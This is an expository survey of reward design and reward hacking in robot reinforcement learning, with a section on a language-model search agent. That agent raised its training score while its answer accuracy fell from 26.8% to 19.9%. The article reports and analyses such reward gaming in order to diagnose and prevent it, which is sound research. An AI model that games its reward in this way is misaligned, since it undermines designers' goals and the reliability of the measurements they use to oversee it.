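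The theorem is a weaker guide to practice than it may seem. A hackable proxy could lead training astray, but Skalse and colleagues stress that this is far from guaranteed. The definition includes every reversal, however small the loss. It also includes good behaviours that score badly on the proxy, which training is unlikely to find. Their example is a dishwashing robot that solves climate change. The proof also covers only environments with finitely many states and actions, whereas a robot's joint angles and torques vary continuously.

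Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues that built flawed proxies for several environments and found reward hacking in five of nine settings. For a designer, the theorem mainly means that inspecting the weights can't establish that a composite reward is safe to optimise unless they are exactly right. Skalse and colleagues conclude that the protection has to come from elsewhere, such as restricting the possible policies or limiting how strongly training optimises the proxy.

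### Adding up over time

The return adds rewards over time as well as across terms, so the rewards from many mediocre moments can make up for missing the one that matters. Huck and colleagues encountered this problem when they used reinforcement learning to look for safety flaws in a mobile robot that delivers parts in a car factory. In their simulation, the learning agent controlled how fast a human worker walked and where the worker turned, and its task was to find movements that made the robot hit the worker.

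At each step, the agent's reward was a risk score. A collision scored between 100 and 200, depending on the speeds of the worker and the robot. If the two were not touching but the robot was moving, the score was e⁻ᵈ, where d is the distance between them, so it was 0.37 at 1 metre and never more than 1. Otherwise the score was zero. These weights strongly favoured a collision, which earned at least as much as 270 steps spent 1 metre from the moving robot.

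The agent still earned reward from near misses. It walked in front of the robot, triggering an emergency stop through the robot's laser scanner, then stepped out of the scanner's field, letting the robot restart. It repeated this until time ran out after 30 seconds. A collision would have brought a large reward, but it was harder to cause and would have ended the episode. In some runs, the repeated near misses stalled the simulation completely. Huck and colleagues added a rule that ended the episode if the agent stayed in the scanner's field too long without a collision, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

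They then replaced the summed reward with the highest risk score of the episode, which the agent received at the last step, with no reward before then. Repeating a near miss no longer added anything, and the team found no reward hacking in these runs. Average computing time fell by 19% to 61%, depending on the set-up. In 24 of 27 comparisons, the agent found more collisions than random testing did, up from 19 with the summed reward.

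This is good evidence that the sum caused the problem, because the risk score stayed the same, but Huck and colleagues emphasise that it is a single case study with one robot. The maximum suited their purpose because one collision is enough to reveal a flaw. It would work badly for a balancing robot, which could earn the full reward for a single upright moment. A designer who wants the robot never to fall might use the minimum instead, because it scores the robot by its worst moment. With either one, the reward arrives only at the end of the episode, so feedback is sparse again.

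### The same trade in a language-model agent

Reward terms can also compensate for one another outside robotics. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a language model that learned to answer questions using a search tool. Its reward was a weighted sum of five terms. One scored the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, another rewarded answers supported by the retrieved text, and the other three penalized too many searches, repeated searches and badly formed commands. The model could give a wrong answer and still earn credit for supported text and avoid all three penalties.

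At about step 500, the agent answered an average of 26.8% of the test questions exactly right. By step 1,000 its accuracy had dropped to 19.9%, even though the training score had climbed to about 0.50. The agent was making about one search per question and scoring about 88% for supported answers, so by those measures it looked efficient and careful. Verma dates the split between reward and accuracy to about step 1,302, but accuracy had already fallen by step 1,000. At step 1,302 the training score collapsed too, as the answers grew too long and were cut off. Doubling the maximum length helped only briefly, and the score collapsed again at step 1,416.

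Verma concludes that adding the terms together caused the failure, and that changing the weights would only have moved the problem. Verma instead multiplied the other four terms by a measure of correctness, so that they counted for almost nothing when the answer was wrong. The evidence for this diagnosis is mixed. In a later comparison, a run with the plain sum performed worse and declined but did not collapse, so the sum alone may not explain the breakdown at step 1,302. These are also one person's experiments on one kind of agent. The other terms were still useful, since when Verma rewarded only correct answers, the agent flooded the search tool with requests and its training collapsed.

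## How a single term misleads: flat curves, missing terms and impossible targets

A reward term can misdirect training even when its weight is sensible. Its curve may be too flat to correct small errors, or its target may be a pose that the robot cannot hold. The reward may also lack a term for a joint that matters. Bora encountered all three problems with one simulated humanoid and worked out the mathematical conditions behind them.

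The robot is 1.91 metres tall and weighs 69 kilograms. Its policy controls 11 joints, five in each leg and one that turns the waist. Separate drives move the arms and neck. Bora trained the policy with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

Every result comes from one researcher's simulation with a single random seed, so there is no second run to show how much was due to chance. The robot's masses assume solid parts, and its torque limits are the simulator's, not those of the intended motors. The study also covers averaged errors, exploration noise and push tests, which concern testing more than the reward.

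### A robot that crept forward when told to stand

A humanoid that walks on command usually has a reward term that compares its velocity v with the commanded velocity c:

r = exp(−|c − v|² / σ²)

This is a bell-shaped curve when plotted against the error. It is 1 when the error is zero and falls towards 0 as the error grows, and the width σ sets how fast it falls. Bora used a width of 0.5 metres per second, which is an ordinary choice. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), which trains several Unitree robots, uses the same curve and width.

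When the command is zero, a robot that drifts at 0.2 metres per second still earns 0.85 of the 1 point available. Bora's policy crept forward every time it received a command to stand.

The proof that this can happen is short. Suppose that drifting at speed v changes the rest of the return by g(v). Bora's example is that stepping slowly forward may be easier to balance than standing still. The robot then earns

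f(v) = exp(−v² / σ²) + g(v)

The slope of the bell is −(2v/σ²) exp(−v²/σ²), which is zero at v = 0, so the slope of f there is just g′(0), the gain from starting to drift. If g′(0) is positive, however small, a slow drift earns more than standing still. The cosine in an uprightness term also has zero slope at the vertical, so it is nearly flat for small tilts.

The proof guarantees some drift but doesn't determine how much. If the gain is proportional to speed, the best speed is roughly g′(0)σ²/2, as long as the drift is slow. With a width of 0.5, a gain of 0.1 points for each metre per second would produce a drift of just over 1 centimetre per second. A drift of 0.2 metres per second would need about 1.4 points for each metre per second.

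Bora's fix was to add a penalty proportional to speed, −λ|v| with λ = 1.5, that applies only when the command is zero. This penalty has a sharp corner at zero speed, so the slope for a robot starting to drift becomes g′(0) − λ. Standing still is then at least a local optimum whenever g′(0) < λ. The table compares the two penalties, assuming a weight of 1 for the bell.

| Drift (m/s) | Reward lost on the bell | Absolute-value cost |
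|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.015 |
| 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.075 |
| 0.1 | 0.039 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.148 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.632 | 0.75 |

With the added penalty, the robot drifted at 0.01 to 0.04 metres per second. Bora gives no drift speed for the earlier policy, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The robot would still move 0.6 to 2.4 metres in a minute if it always drifted in the same direction.

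A penalty on speed cannot bring the robot back to where it started. *PGX* (2026) describes a system for long humanoid tasks that combine walking and handling objects, and adds a separate controller to correct the robot's position. Without deliberate disturbances, a standing humanoid drifted 3 to 4 centimetres. When the team repeatedly displaced the base, the controller reduced the 90th percentile of the largest drift in each stage of the task from 54 centimetres to 9. *PGX* does not trace the drift to the reward, so it doesn't confirm Bora's explanation.

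Too strong a penalty on movement causes a different failure. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) varied the weight of a velocity term for Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum with a motor only at its middle joint. Without the term, Acrobot stayed near its target for 1.41 seconds on average. Moderate weights raised this to between 3.2 and 3.4 seconds, but once the velocity term dominated, the time fell almost to zero. For a humanoid, a heavy penalty on movement could discourage the step it needs to recover from a push.

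### Steeper curves and what they cost

Another way to correct small errors is to leave out the square and use exp(−|e|/σ), where e is the error. This curve has a pointed top, so with a width σ of 0.5, an error of 0.01 lowers the reward by about 0.02, roughly fifty times as much as on the bell curve. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025), which trains legged robots to mimic movements in real time, uses this form for its tracking terms.

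Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Light-Loco-Parkour*, combine the two shapes in the uprightness term for a 90-centimetre humanoid that climbs and vaults over obstacles:

r_up = exp(−2s²) + 0.1 exp(−s)

Here, s is the sine of the torso's tilt. At 1 degree, the small pointed part loses nearly three times as much reward as the bell, but at 10 degrees the bell loses nearly four times as much as the pointed part. The combination therefore gives the robot some reward for correcting even a slight lean.

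Other variants still have zero slope at the target. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a narrow bell to a wide one, which makes the curve steeper close to the target. *HuMBLE* (2026) adds a squared penalty to deal with large errors, where a bell is nearly flat.

That outer part of the curve can also cause problems. On Chen and colleagues' hardest terrains, such as stepping stones and balance beams, a policy trained from scratch tended to stop in front of the obstacle. It never crossed when the bell-shaped velocity term was the only reward for moving forward. They attribute this to the robot's avoidance of falls, but the shape of the curve probably contributes. With a width of 0.5 and a command of 1 metre per second, for example, a stationary robot earns 2% of the term and one moving at 0.3 metres per second earns only 14%, which is a small gain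 for the risk of falling. Chen and colleagues added a bonus of 1.5 points per step whenever the robot's forward speed was between 30% and 150% of the command.

Raising the weight of a bell-shaped term doesn't remove its flat top. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), an AI agent ran experiments on a four-legged robot. Higher tracking weights raised the total reward to 174.1, but the velocity error worsened to 0.282. At least part of the reward increase came from the weights themselves, because a larger weight gives more points for the same behaviour.

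A narrower bell-shaped reward curve is steeper near the target, but it can make the robot give up too much stability for accuracy. *HuMI* (2026), which teaches humanoids to handle objects from human demonstrations, tried holding the hands to a tolerance of 1 centimetre and 5 degrees throughout a movement. This made the robot's whole body less stable when it had to squat and pick something up.

*HuB* (2025) measured the effect of width more fully. It trains a Unitree G1 to hold extreme poses by tracking human movements adapted to the robot's body. Each row of the table covers 100 simulated episodes of Swallow Balance, in which the robot stands on one leg with its torso horizontal.

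| Width of position term (m) | Success | Mean position error (mm) | Slip of support foot (mm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 97% | 68 | 104 |
| 0.3 | 99% | 90 | 107 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 83 | 81 |
| 1.2 | 73% | 224 | 55 |

The widest curve produced the steadiest support foot and by far the worst tracking. On a bell curve that wide, an error of 0.22 metres lowers the term by only about 3%. The effect depends on the task, though, because the success rate for a high kick was 99% or 100% at every width.

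*HuB* settled on a deliberately loose 0.6 metres. A human pose may not balance on a robot whose mass is distributed differently, and a flat curve lets the robot shift its centre of mass without losing much reward. A flat curve is therefore useful when the target is slightly wrong. It mainly allows drift when the robot is told to stand still, because zero is exactly the speed the designers want.

### A joint with no reward term

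Bora's reward for rough terrain had no term for the angle of the waist. An earlier penalty on it came from a configuration for a robot that turns by rotating its legs at the hips. Bora's robot has no joints that do this, so Bora removed the penalty. The trained robot then kept its waist twisted to the 45-degree limit at every step.

Nothing in the training log looked wrong. The uncorrected policy had a higher mean reward than the corrected one (27.4 vs. 25.7), and the robot fell in fewer episodes (2.8% vs. 5.3%).

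A joint angle with no reward term of its own still affects the return indirectly, for instance by moving the centre of mass a little. If this effect rises steadily across the joint's range, the best angle is at the end of that range, even if the effect is small. Bora does not identify this effect for the waist.

A squared penalty, −μ(q − q₀)², can pull the best angle q back towards the default q₀. Bora shows that it keeps the best angle off the limit if the slope of the indirect effect is always less than 2μ times the distance from the default to the limit. But this penalty is also flat near its target, so some offset remains. If the indirect effect adds 0.1 points per radian, a penalty with μ = 0.1 leaves the waist about 29 degrees from the default, and one with μ = 1 leaves it about 3 degrees away.

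In the final version, Bora gave the waist a target instead. The policy received a commanded angle and earned a bell-shaped reward for matching it. The angle was zero half the time and otherwise up to 0.7 radians (40 degrees) to either side. At the end of each training stage, the mean waist error was less than 4 degrees.

The comparison between the twisted and corrected policies is weaker than it looks. They trained on different rewards, so their totals are not on the same scale, and with one seed the difference in falls could be chance. If the difference is real, the twisted robot fell less. Its reward left out the designer's preference about posture, which is a milder fault than failing to balance.

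A policy with a higher total reward can also perform worse on a physical robot. *From Festival Video to the Stage* (2026) trained a commercial humanoid to dance. One policy scored a reward of 35.4, below its predecessor's 40.3, but performed better on the real robot. The team had trained it with simulated drift in its position estimates, so it learned to rely on them less. This increased its tracking error in simulation and reduced its reward.

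Several other projects have terms that would discourage a twisted waist. *HULK* (2026), which trains humanoids for tasks that require force, penalises the square of the waist's rotation. Huang and colleagues penalise waist angles beyond 1.4 radians (80 degrees) and extreme hip and knee angles. *Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* penalises joints that pass their soft limits, to stop the policy from relying on unrealistic or unsafe configurations. *Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions* (2025) penalises a simulated one-legged robot for time spent with its knee bent backward. These terms suggest that designers expect the problem, but they don't show what happens when the penalties are absent.

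*HuB* tested removing one of its reward terms, a penalty for a foot that touches the ground when it should be in the air, or the reverse. Without it, success fell from 100% to 74% on Swallow Balance and to 62% on the high kick. The mean position error on the kick hardly changed, from 67.2 to 67.7 millimetres, so the tracking terms did not make up for the missing penalty. The success criterion is strict, because any wrong contact counts as a failure. Wrong contacts on the kick averaged less than one frame, so many must have been brief touches.

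A reward doesn't need a separate term for every joint. *BeyondMimic* (2025) trains humanoids to copy whole-body movements with as few as three penalties, for joint limits, jerky actions and collisions between body parts. Its main reward compares the robot's body parts with a reference movement, so a badly twisted waist would normally increase the tracking error.

### A pose that the robot could not hold

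To teach the robot to stand on one leg, Bora wrote a reference motion by hand, a sequence of joint angles for the robot to copy. The reward for such a motion combines a bell-shaped tracking term with a large penalty for falling. All the angles were within the joints' limits, but in the lifted pose the centre of mass was 0.21 metres to the side of the support foot, so the pose was not statically balanced.

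A robot may pass through such a pose during a fast movement, but it can't stay there. If its centre of mass is 1 metre high and its foot presses on the ground at the foot's centre, the sideways distance between those two points doubles in 0.42 seconds, according to the pendulum equation.

Bora's seven changes, described earlier, failed to produce this stance. Bora explains that if the robot cannot perform the reference motion without falling, no policy can follow it. The fall penalty then steers training towards a motion that the robot can perform and that still scores well for tracking. This motion may have quite different foot contacts, such as both feet on the ground.

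Adding reward terms changes which of the possible motions scores best, but it can't make the original pose possible because the robot's mass, the size of its feet and gravity stay the same.

Bora repaired the pose itself by tilting the support leg sideways at the hip and turning the ankle by the same angle in the opposite direction to keep the sole flat. Each degree of tilt moved the centre of mass by about 0.0095 metres. Closing the whole gap would have taken about 22 degrees. Bora used 20, within the joint's 27-degree limit, which left an offset of 0.02 metres. When the simulator played back the repaired motion without learned corrections, the lifted foot stayed off the ground throughout.

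Repairing the reference was not enough for learning, however. A policy that had to discover the sideways lean from the reward moved the joint only 1 to 3 degrees, not 20. Bora therefore proposes adding the reference directly to the motor targets:

target angle = default angle + 0.5 × action + reference offset

With an action of zero, the robot performs the repaired motion, so the policy only has to learn corrections. Bora gives no success rate for a trained policy on this stance. The playback shows that the robot can lift its foot in simulation, but not that the policy learned to keep the robot balanced against disturbances.

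The impossible pose may not fully explain the seven failures, because a workable one-leg stance needed only a small lean, about 20 degrees from the reference at the hip and ankle. In principle, a strong enough reward for lifting the foot could have made that stance score higher than the reference pose. Training apparently had trouble finding the stance even when the reference included the lean.

### Reward hacking or an infeasible specification?

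A robot that keeps both feet down can avoid the fall penalty and copy most of the pose. If its total reward is high, it fits the definition of reward hacking, since it hasn't done the task. Bora classes the reference as a specification error that no optimiser can repair. The distinction determines what the designer should fix. A better reward got the brick-flipping arm to stack the brick, but no reward could have made Bora's robot hold the specified pose.

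A rough calculation suggests that the original tracking term may not have favoured standing on two feet. In a two-footed version that Bora describes, the lifting hip missed its target by 59 degrees. A leaning one-leg stance would have missed the original reference by about 20 degrees at both the support hip and the support ankle. If every joint counts equally, the leaning stance's squared error would be less than a quarter of the two-footed stance's. But a robot learning to lean falls often, and each fall brings a large penalty. An impossible reference combined with a local optimum therefore seems a more likely explanation than reward hacking, although the estimate ignores errors in the other joints.

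Robots also keep both feet down when a one-leg stance is possible. *HuB* trained OmniH2O, an earlier motion-tracking method, on the same balance motions as its own. On a physical G1, OmniH2O never lifted the leg in two one-legged poses and failed all five trials of each, while *HuB* succeeded in all ten. Yet for the simpler pose, OmniH2O's mean position error relative to the robot's base was 32.1 millimetres, only slightly higher than the 29.6 for *HuB*, even though OmniH2O kept both feet down.

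Missing information can produce a similar failure. In *A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight published humanoid policies on 90 one-leg motions. None held a clean stance, and the strongest stayed up by hopping or putting the other foot down. The team's policy succeeded on 89. It receives the position and velocity of the centre of mass relative to the support foot, which together determine the capture point. The robot can calculate both from its joint sensors and gyroscope. The comparison favours the new policy because the team trained it on similar motions, while the others were general-purpose. Removing the centre-of-mass information is a better test, and it lowered the new policy's success rate by 43 percentage points.

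Designers therefore cannot tell from a planted foot which fault caused it, but they can check for an impossible pose before training. *HuB* discards any motion in which the centre of mass is more than 0.2 metres from the centre of the support foot. Bora's pose would have narrowly exceeded that limit. The filter is loose for the G1, whose foot extends less than 3 centimetres to either side of its centre, according to Zhou and colleagues. Many of the remaining poses could still topple the robot if it copied them exactly, which is another reason for *HuB*'s wide tracking curve. *HuB* did not test training without the filter, so the filter's contribution is unknown.

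Other teams adjust the target or its weight. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) reduces the tracking rewards when the horizontal distance between the reference's centre of mass and centre of pressure suggests that it is unstable. Chen and colleagues have a simulated robot track a rough motion taken from video, then use its best rollout as the next reference. The new reference satisfies the simulated physics and motor limits because the robot has already performed it. They extended one climbing motion from a 45-centimetre obstacle to a 75-centimetre one by raising the obstacle 5 to 10 centimetres at a time. The humanoid in *From Festival Video to the Stage* danced for 22 seconds on a hard floor without a safety rope, but failed in sections on one leg. The team changed the choreography to address those failures.

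## What the training record can reveal

The total reward doesn't show which terms produced it. The simplest check is to log every reward term separately and plot the terms beside a measure of task success. Training code already computes each term before adding them up, so logging them takes almost no extra work.

### Reading the terms beside the task

Suppose a humanoid is meant to walk as far as it can in an episode of 1,000 steps, or 15 seconds. At each step it earns up to 1 point for uprightness, 1 point if it has not fallen, and 2 points for each metre per second of forward speed. The task measure is the robot's distance from the start when the episode ends. The table gives invented averages from three points in training.

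| | Round 500 | Round 3,000 | Round 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps before the episode ends | 60 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Uprightness, average per step | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Uprightness, episode total | 48 | 368 | 990 |
| Survival bonus, episode total | 60 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Speed term, episode total | 36 | 320 | 40 |
| Total reward | 144 | 1,088 | 2,030 |
| Distance from the start (m) | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.3 |

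Up to round 3,000, every row rises and the robot is learning to walk. Between rounds 3,000 and 10,000, the total reward nearly doubles, but the distance falls back to 0.3 metres. The separate terms show that the robot gained 1,222 points for uprightness and survival but lost 280 for speed, so it now stands almost still. An engineer who plotted only the total, or only the uprightness term, would see progress throughout.

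An ordinary failure to learn looks different. If the robot still fell after 60 steps at round 10,000, but with an average uprightness of 0.99, its episode total would be about 155, hardly more than at round 500. Its per-step average would match the standing robot's, so only the episode's length or total would distinguish the two.

All the terms can also be high while the task measure is low. If the speed term measured velocity relative to the robot's own body, a robot walking in small circles could earn the maximum reward from every term and end up where it started. Adjusting the weights would not help, because the fault would be in what the terms measure. Plots show such a fault only if someone has chosen a task measure that detects it. Nobody had chosen one for Bora's twisted waist, and all the logged numbers looked good.

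### Faulty reward or failed learning?

When a robot fails at its task, it may already be getting the highest return its reward allows, or training may have missed a behaviour that scores higher. Designers can tell which by scoring the intended behaviour under the same reward. To do this, they need a policy that does the task, such as a hand-scripted controller, a recorded demonstration that the simulator can replay, or an earlier policy. They run it from the same starting positions and with the same termination rules as the learned policy, then compare the average returns. If the intended behaviour scores lower, the reward favours the wrong behaviour, and if it scores higher, the problem is in training.

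In the example above, a scripted controller that walked at 1 metre per second for the whole episode with an average uprightness of 0.95 would earn 3,950 points, against 2,030 for the standing robot. The reward already favours walking, but training did not produce it. Further training would not have helped if the weight on speed had been 0.03 instead of 2, because the walker, whose torso sways a little, would have earned 1,980 points and the standing robot about 1,991.

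The comparison policy has to do the task well. If the scripted walker fell after 500 steps, it would earn only 1,975 points with the original weights, less than the standing robot, and designers might wrongly blame the reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the same flawed walker earns about 392 points and the standing robot 203, so the order reverses. Designers should compare discounted returns because training acts on those.

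The standing robot under the *REvolve* reward fits the definition of reward hacking even though a perfect walker would earn more, so the result alone can't determine whether to call the behaviour reward hacking. Designers can help training get past such a local optimum or change the reward so that standing earns less, but they can't tell from the comparison which will be easier.

In 2023, researchers trained simulated humanoids to take up poses using a reward from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written description. The robots usually fell over after reaching the pose, even though they received the reward at every step. When the researchers plotted the reward over an episode, it typically dropped at the end if the robot fell. They explained that a policy that did not fall would have earned more than the ones they trained, so they blamed the optimisation of the policy,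 not the reward.

The drop shows that a fallen robot scores less than one holding the pose, although this is not a direct comparison of two complete policies. As further support, the robots fell less when the researchers kept the same reward but began training with short episodes and gradually lengthened them. They left this change out of their final experiments because they mainly wanted to show that the method worked with standard algorithms.

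Designers can run a similar check without a competent policy by placing the simulated robot in the wanted and unwanted postures and comparing the reward per step. If kneeling scores as much as standing, they have found a gap in the reward before training begins. The comparison doesn't include the falls and effort involved in reaching each posture, so equal scores are more informative than unequal ones.

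### Comparing with a base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build a comparison with another policy into the definition of reward hacking. They start from a base policy, which represents the kind of behaviour that the designer had in mind when writing the reward. A proxy reward R̃ is reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward R over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimised for R̃ does worse by the true reward than the base policy:

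J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

J is the average return. Requiring correlation excludes rewards that never made sense, such as a reward for doing the exact opposite of the task. This requirement is also much weaker than the condition Skalse and colleagues derived for an unhackable proxy, which few real rewards could meet.

One of the paper's examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is based on total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary human driving, high speeds and short commutes go together. After training on average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from −2,280 for the base policy to −57,380. The other four settings were pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a language model and a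 small grid world, none of which involves a legged robot. In all four, the true reward also fell below the base policy's level.

The definition fits the uprightness term well. If a controller walks and occasionally falls, the robot's torso is vertical while it is on its feet and tilted when it is down, so uprightness correlates with standing in those runs. The robot never kneels in them, so they don't show whether the correlation holds for kneeling. Training can then push the robot to kneel.

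A designer applying the definition to a real run needs both the reward and the task measure. A badly trained policy can fall below the base policy on both, and the inequality, read literally, would count this as reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid this in their definition of a *hackable* proxy by requiring the policy to be optimal for the proxy. In practice, a learned policy that earns more reward than the base policy but does the task worse suggests a faulty reward, while one that does worse on both measures suggests a failure to learn.

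The choice of base policy determines what counts as reward hacking. The standing robot in the table does worse than a controller that walks 5 metres but better than one that falls at once. A robot that improves slightly on a poor controller is not hacking its reward by this definition, even if it is still far from walking well.

### One value estimate per term

Plots of past rewards show how much each term has contributed, but not which term most influences the robot's actions. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by splitting the predictions of future reward, which many algorithms learn along with the policy, into a separate prediction for each reward term.

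Such an algorithm learns a function Q(s, a), which estimates the return if the robot takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy. Training adjusts the policy towards actions with a higher Q. MacGlashan and colleagues give the network one output for each reward term instead of a single output for the total. Each output Qᵢ learns to predict the future discounted reward from its own term. The algorithm then recovers the overall estimate as a weighted sum:

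Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + … + wₙQₙ(s, a)

This holds because the reward is a weighted sum, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The policy still trains on the overall Q, so it maximises the same reward as before.

To measure how much a term affects the robot's choices, one could remove it, find the best policy for the remaining terms and see how far the actions change. That would require a new training run for every term. MacGlashan and colleagues instead measure how much removing the term would change a single small improvement of the action:

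Iᵢ = λ ‖∇ₐQ − ∇ₐQ₋ᵢ‖

Here Q₋ᵢ is the weighted sum without term i, ∇ₐ is the slope with respect to the action, and λ is the size of the step. They call Iᵢ the influence of the term. Since Q and Q₋ᵢ differ by exactly wᵢQᵢ, the formula simplifies to

Iᵢ = λ ‖wᵢ ∇ₐQᵢ‖

A reward term's influence depends on how steeply its predicted reward changes with the action, not on how large the prediction is. If the robot will receive nearly the same amount from a term whatever it does next, that term has little influence, even if it supplies most of the return.

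Suppose a robot is standing securely and can vary one torque. Its expected return is 400 points from the survival bonus and 30 from the speed term. One more unit of torque would change the survival estimate by 0.5 points and the speed estimate by 6. Survival makes up 93% of the expected return but only 8% of the combined influence. If a push brings the robot close to falling, the survival estimate starts to depend strongly on the next torque, and its influence rises.

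MacGlashan and colleagues observed a shift in the relative influence of reward terms in Bipedal Walker Hardcore, a simulated two-legged robot on an obstacle course. In one run of a trained policy, the forward-progress term had more influence than the penalty for falling except at two points. At the first, the walker was in danger of falling into a pit, and the forward term became dominant again once the walker was stable. At the second, the walker got stuck and stayed on its feet instead of falling.

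The separate estimates can also expose failures that the reward didn't cause. In Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft simulation, the predicted landing reward stayed flat near the end of the episode while the actual return changed. MacGlashan and colleagues found that the simulator waited many steps after touchdown before giving the reward, and that the agent's observations stayed constant during that wait. After they added an observation that measured the time since the craft had stopped moving, the correlation between predicted and actual landing returns over the last 25 steps rose from 0.52 to almost 1. A designer who had seen only a poor total might have changed the landing reward unnecessarily.

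Lunar Lander also has a shaping term for staying upright. This term and those for position and velocity had a large influence throughout training, and MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that the agent may have relied on them too heavily. The reward for landing, which represents success, had almost no influence early on.

### A walker held back by its falling penalty

The clearest use of influence for balancing robots is with the same two-legged walker. Its reward has terms for forward progress and a steady head, and penalties for effort and falling. A policy that acts at random is far more likely to fall than to walk, so the robot learns about falling first. Early in training, the falling penalty had much more influence than forward progress. The robot stood still, and its predicted and actual rewards for forward progress were both close to zero.

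MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that the penalty was discouraging exploration. They raised its weight gradually from 0.01 to 1. With this schedule, forward progress dominated the robot's decisions from early in training. In ten trials of each version, the robot moved forward significantly more over the first 200,000 updates than it did with a constant weight.

The weight schedule is hard to reproduce from the paper. The formula is w = tanh(β(t − τ)), with β = 0.0004 and τ = 100 updates, which would bring the weight above 0.96 after about 5,000 updates. MacGlashan and colleagues say the weight came close to 1 after a million, so the constants or their units may be wrong.

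The reward with the full falling penalty eventually produced good policies without the schedule, so walking, the intended behaviour, must have earned more than standing all along. By that comparison, this was a failure to learn, even though the remedy was a temporary change to the reward.

Learning several estimates is harder than learning one, and a first version of the method performed worse than soft actor-critic, the standard algorithm it was based on. MacGlashan and colleagues corrected this by changing how the algorithm combined its estimates and adding a procedure that reduces conflicts between the terms' updates. The final version matched or exceeded soft actor-critic's scores, but on the walker it ran at 26 updates a second instead of 174.

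They also state several limits. The method requires a reward with several terms, and they studied only weighted sums. The estimates describe the current policy, so putting new weights into the formula doesn't show how the robot would behave after retraining with those weights. The estimates are predictions, so they may be wrong. Calculating influence requires a Q-function, and the link between estimates and actions is weaker in methods that improve the policy directly from observed returns.

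This last limit matters for humanoids because many projects, including Bora's, use PPO, which normally estimates the value of a situation but not of each possible action. Huang and colleagues use their separate value estimates to improve training, not to diagnose it.

Engineers can get some of the same information from a finished policy if they have a simulator. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) runs the simulation forward from a chosen moment and records the future reward from each term, which requires no retraining. A language model splits the reward code into terms and explains the resulting plots. The system matched users' questions to the right analysis tool with a reported accuracy of 96.7%, but this figure does not measure the accuracy of its explanations. The test case was a set of connected water tanks.

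### Sudden drops in true performance

A reward that looks safe in a small experiment may fail when the learner improves. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested flawed proxy rewards in an Atari game and in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, mainly varying the size of the neural network. In the five settings with reward hacking, larger networks ended up with lower true reward, and in four of those the drop was sudden.

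Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same traffic simulation. When the proxy was average speed, smaller networks learned to merge the self-driving cars into traffic with only a slight disturbance. Networks above a certain size stopped the cars on the ramp. A designer extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted this, because the behaviour changed in kind.

Longer training can also lower the true reward. In the Atari game, the true reward gave more weight to smooth movement than the proxy did. Both rose at first, but the true reward fell as training continued. Designers of a humanoid should therefore keep plotting the task measure until the end of the run, and again after enlarging the network or giving the robot finer control.

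A strong correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward doesn't rule out reward hacking. Pan and colleagues calculated this correlation across 30 rollouts of individual policies and usually found it strongly positive, even where training on the proxy had lowered the true reward. Within a single policy, the rollouts that score higher on the proxy can also score higher on the true reward, while training makes the policy worse overall.

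Sometimes designers can't measure the true outcome often enough to plot it. For such cases, Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies as anomalies by comparing an unknown policy with a trusted one that performed acceptably. They ran the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compared the probabilities that the two policies gave to each action in the same situation. They flagged the unknown policy if the difference was large.

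The detectors were scored by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 50%. A detector that averaged the differences over a run scored 88.9% in one traffic setting but only 45.2% in the pandemic simulation. Another, which used the range of the differences, scored 88.1% in the pandemic simulation but 57.1% in a different traffic setting. Every detector scored below 60% in at least one setting, and each test covered only 10 to 23 policies.

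A balancing robot's unusual policy may be a better one. For example, a humanoid that learns to recover by stepping will differ from a trusted controller that only bends its ankles. A simulator can also directly measure how long the robot stays on its feet, so this kind of detector is more useful for goals that are hard to measure, such as a natural gait.

### Automated readers of reward curves

Reading a dozen curves after every run is slow, and several systems now use a language model to do it. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), the first of these, asks GPT-4 for 16 reward functions at a time, trains a simulated robot on each and keeps the one with the best task score. The reward code must return its terms separately so that the system can record each one, along with the task score, at several points in training. GPT-4 then receives these numbers and revises the code. Its prompt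 includes advice on terms that stay flat or are much larger than the others.

Ma and colleagues tested whether the separate reward terms helped by giving GPT-4 only the task score. The average result on their Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%, and it fell much more for robots with more complex bodies. They explain that the task score shows whether a reward works but not why. This is good evidence that the curves contain useful information, but the test measured how well the resulting robots performed, not how often GPT-4 identified the right fault. The system also chooses among rewards by task score, so it can discard a hacked reward without identifying what is wrong with it.

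Later systems don't always require separate reward terms. The prompt in *Debate2Create* (2025), which uses language models to design a robot's body and reward together, makes them an optional output.

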